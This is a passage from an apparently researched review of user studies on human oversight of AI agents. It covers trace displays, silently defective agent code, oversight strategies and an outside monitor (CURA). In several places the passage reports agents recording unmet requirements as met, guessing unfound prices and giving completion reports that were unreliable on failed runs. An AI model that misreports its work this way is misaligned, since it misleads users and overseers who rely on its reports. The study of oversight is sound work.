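The ranking is suggestive at best, because each display had its own questions and only two of the answers shown with each were wrong. One unusually difficult question could account for much of the gap. People also spent over two minutes longer with the specification than with the other displays and went back to the full trace more often, so some of its advantage may come from the extra work.

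People's explanations for their mistakes are more informative than the percentages. Six of the 12 said they accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows the outline of the work but not what happened at each step. For the aquarium, a box labelled "find ticket prices" would look the same whether the agent had found the price or guessed it.

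Leaving out the process causes a different problem. Some participants couldn't relate the specification's separate items to what the agent had done, and one said its "context is very torn apart". People seem to need the order of events to understand a run, even though a plausible order can mislead them.

### Faster and more confident

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Selecting a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and highlighted the evidence on a screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

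Twelve new participants judged four answers with this redesigned trace and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use a web browser to check it.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to spot a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
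| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. The interval for time also includes zero, so the faster error finding could be due to chance. The interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero, and the estimate is based on 11 missed errors with each display.

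The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each trace, but rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the redesigned one.

The redesigned trace may also make people less likely to doubt wrong answers. With the ordinary trace, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than when they accepted a right one (5.05). That hesitation is useful because it gives them a reason to look again before acting on the answer. With the redesigned trace, they were about equally confident when they accepted wrong answers (4.82) and right ones (4.71). The sample is small enough that this could be partly due to chance, but an interface that makes people equally sure of right and wrong answers is worse in one important respect than one that only takes longer to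 read.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A working version that relied on the agent's reports might do the same. Participants also tended to check what was easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

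*HANSEL*, the display that opens the web pages behind a browser agent's answer, had similar results. Participants' confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL, compared with 4.82 with a chat. They submitted the right answer in 82.1% of tasks with HANSEL and 75.0% with the chat, a difference that could easily be chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, they corrected it 67.9% of the time with HANSEL and 60.7% with the chat. Some participants examined the pages themselves, while others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps.

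A better display can help people find errors. Sidekick roughly halved the number of errors left in a spreadsheet, but each entry in that spreadsheet had an original score to compare it with. Someone checking the aquarium answer has to find out what the right price would have been.

### Silent errors in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on the gap between feeling careful and catching errors. Thirty-six people each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a *blatant* defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a *silent* defect and passed the check.

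Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They had to pass it to move on to the next task, so a blatant defect was hard to overlook. With silent defects, they had to decide for themselves that something needed a closer look.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence hardly changed in the second half of the experiment, even though by then they had seen how their first three solutions turned out.

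Most people did check. In one task, the code had to add up a club member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks:

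| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop is from tasks where people checked anything to tasks where they checked something relevant. In 23 tasks, people made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they saw the evidence but misread it.

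Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. *Perceived* oversight is how well people think they checked, *behavioural* oversight is what they visibly did, and *effective* oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. Counting taps or page views measures only behavioural oversight.

Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, but their gaze didn't reliably show whether they were checking effectively. Overall, their eyes settled on fewer points per minute in tasks where they fixed the defect (147) than in tasks where they didn't (167). But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the difference was reversed. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish successes from failures either.

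Time was a better sign of whether people had fixed the silent defect. On the tasks where they fixed it, they spent 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 on the others, and went without typing for a larger share of the time. The same 16 people also rated their checking almost a point more thorough, out of five, on the task where they succeeded. Asking people how carefully they checked may therefore be more useful than asking whether they are sure.

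A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a blatant one, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second group had only six people, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks.

The 39% isn't a general rate at which people find errors, because the researchers planted the defects and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

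### Preventing errors instead of catching them

If people are poor at spotting an agent's errors, it may be better to reduce the number of errors. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person.

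Strategy more reliably affected how often people faced a problematic action than whether they corrected it once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening didn't improve as much. No strategy was best on every participant rating.

Participants' comments help explain this. People had a stop button, but they also had to recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement. Chen and colleagues conclude that more human involvement doesn't by itself make oversight effective. This fits the coding experiment, where nearly everyone was actively involved but most silent defects still got through.

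Developers already do some of this preventive work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. They found that the developers set limits for coding agents in advance, planned with them, watched them work and reviewed the results.

A plan can cover only what someone thinks of beforehand. The aquarium family could have prevented one error by stating that they live in Washington, but they couldn't have known that the agent would fail to find a ticket price. Checking the plan and checking the result therefore deal with partly different mistakes.

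### Which remedies are worth adding?

**Listing assumptions** helps most with choices the user never specified. Magentic-UI tended to take the easiest path through a website. On the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which puts all its prices on one page, it assumed that the family lived in Washington. The aquarium's site has a box for residents to tick, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Neither assumption is visible in the final answer, but a user who reads "assumed you are not a Washington resident" knows at once whether it is true.

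On a phone, the list of assumptions could include the default delivery address, a pre-selected size or a setting that lets the shop substitute items. The list has to be short, and someone has to decide what belongs on it. In the final study, two participants worried that a short list meant the display had left something out. The list won't include assumptions that the agent doesn't recognise as assumptions.

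**Showing what the agent didn't find** would address the aquarium error. Users are much less likely to accept "Child's ticket: not found, estimated" without thinking than a total. One participant ranked the specification highest because it could show gaps, while the flowchart and the cited summary made the results seem more certain than the runs justified. *HANSEL* includes a more extreme case, in which an agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar near a museum from its general knowledge, without finding the answer on any page. The display would have no evidence to show for that answer, and the user would see that it was missing.

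This looks like the most promising remedy here for silent errors, because it directs attention to the part of the answer that needs checking. But no experiment has tested it separately, and people spotted only 13 of 24 wrong answers with the redesigned trace, which already had a symbol for missing information. The remedy also depends on a system that can distinguish found values from guessed ones. A separate program could help by searching the saved screens for each number in the answer and flagging any that don't appear.

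**Linking claims to screenshots** saves the user from searching for evidence, but a convincing screenshot can still leave out something the user needs to know. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing all the information they would have relied on themselves. A screenshot of a $4 carton of milk confirms the price but doesn't show the cheaper carton further down the shop's list.

About a third of the claims in the coding agents' reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. Claims of this kind need a link to the action that verified them.

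**Marking uncertainty** is useful only if the marks are selective. Models that judge phone runs report high confidence almost every time, so their ratings would be of little use to the user. An outside monitor might do better. *CURA* (2026) describes one for computer-use agents that tracks the agent's effort, its reasoning and the changes on the screen, and raises an alarm when signs of trouble accumulate. It ignores the agent's own completion report, which was a poor signal on failed runs.

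Alarms brought in a leading AI model to intervene in 38 runs, and 23 of 70 failed runs recovered. At least 32 of the failed runs therefore got no help. A phone could send such alarms to the user instead, but a user may not repair as many runs as the model did. The user would also need to know that a run without an alarm can still be wrong.

A warning might also make people check more carefully, as the blatant defects seemed to do. The effect would probably fade if most warnings turned out to be false.

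Both *HANSEL* and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* raise the possibility of making users think before they accept an answer. For example, a phone could ask "Which day are you going?" before it shows the date on the tickets, so that the user would compare that date with their own answer. Neither study tested this. Such questions would be tedious on every task but reasonable before an expensive booking.

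### When a small error doesn't matter

Accepting an error isn't always a failure of oversight. In the opening study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". The aquarium error may also be acceptable, because if the passes save the family $200, an error of $20 doesn't change the decision to buy them.

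Careful checking is also slow. With the redesigned trace, people took 221 seconds per answer and spotted 54% of the wrong ones. If a phone agent is wrong in one run out of five, a check like that would catch an error in about 11% of runs, so it would be worthwhile only if a missed error wasted more than about 34 minutes of the user's time. For most everyday tasks, it makes more sense to glance at the result and accept an occasional mistake.

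People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time or when the system had been doing well. One participant in the experiment said that the programming tasks "felt low stakes" and didn't seem worth the effort. The experiment may therefore underestimate how well people check when a mistake would have consequences for them.

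This is a good reason to check less, but it doesn't explain why people were so confident after missing a defect. People who believe they checked an answer properly have no reason to look again before relying on it for something important, as they might if they knew they had only skimmed it. Users also can't tell how serious an error is until they find it. A wrong ticket price and a wrong date may look equally harmless in a summary, but the wrong date sends the family to the aquarium on a day it's closed.

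Habit can also make people miss mistakes. A user who reasonably skims twenty grocery orders may then skim a flight booking the same way. The sharp drop in the coding experiment after a single correct task is weak evidence of this. A phone agent could help by making consequential tasks look different from routine ones, with the date, recipient or amount shown separately.

### What should carry over to phones?

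Overconfidence will very probably carry over to phone agents, since it appeared with both browser and coding agents and nothing about it depends on the device. A plausible process is also likely to mislead phone users, perhaps more than it misleads users of browser and coding agents, because the trace shows familiar apps and taps they might have made themselves.

The detection rates are much less likely to carry over. Participants knew they were there to judge the agent's work, and in the browser studies about half or more of the answers were wrong. The best phone agents fail in roughly a fifth of MobileWorld's tasks, and a user who has seen several good runs in a row may barely look at the next one. The people in the browser studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also worked for a technology company and had used agents before. For these reasons, ordinary phone users might find fewer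 errors.

But many phone tasks are easier to judge than the ones in these experiments. People know which milk they buy and which Alex they meant, so they can recognise a wrong item or recipient without reconstructing how the agent chose it. The pizza task was like this, and only one of its nine attempts ended wrong. Phone users will probably do worst with answers they can't recognise as right or wrong, such as the lowest price across three shops.

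The knowledge people need to spot an agent's mistakes can fade. Someone who has let an agent do the shopping for a year may no longer know what milk usually costs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events and situations that demand familiarity and skill, which is when oversight matters most.

The time savings may not carry over to a small screen. The redesigned trace put the answer, the requirements, the assumptions, the text and the screenshots side by side, and several participants found it overwhelming even on a computer. A phone would have to show them one after another, so the user would need to remember a requirement while looking for the evidence. *HANSEL* also reopens live web pages with the agent's filters in place. Many app screens have no address to reopen, so a phone would usually have to show saved screenshots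 instead, which display the agent's filters but don't let the user change them.
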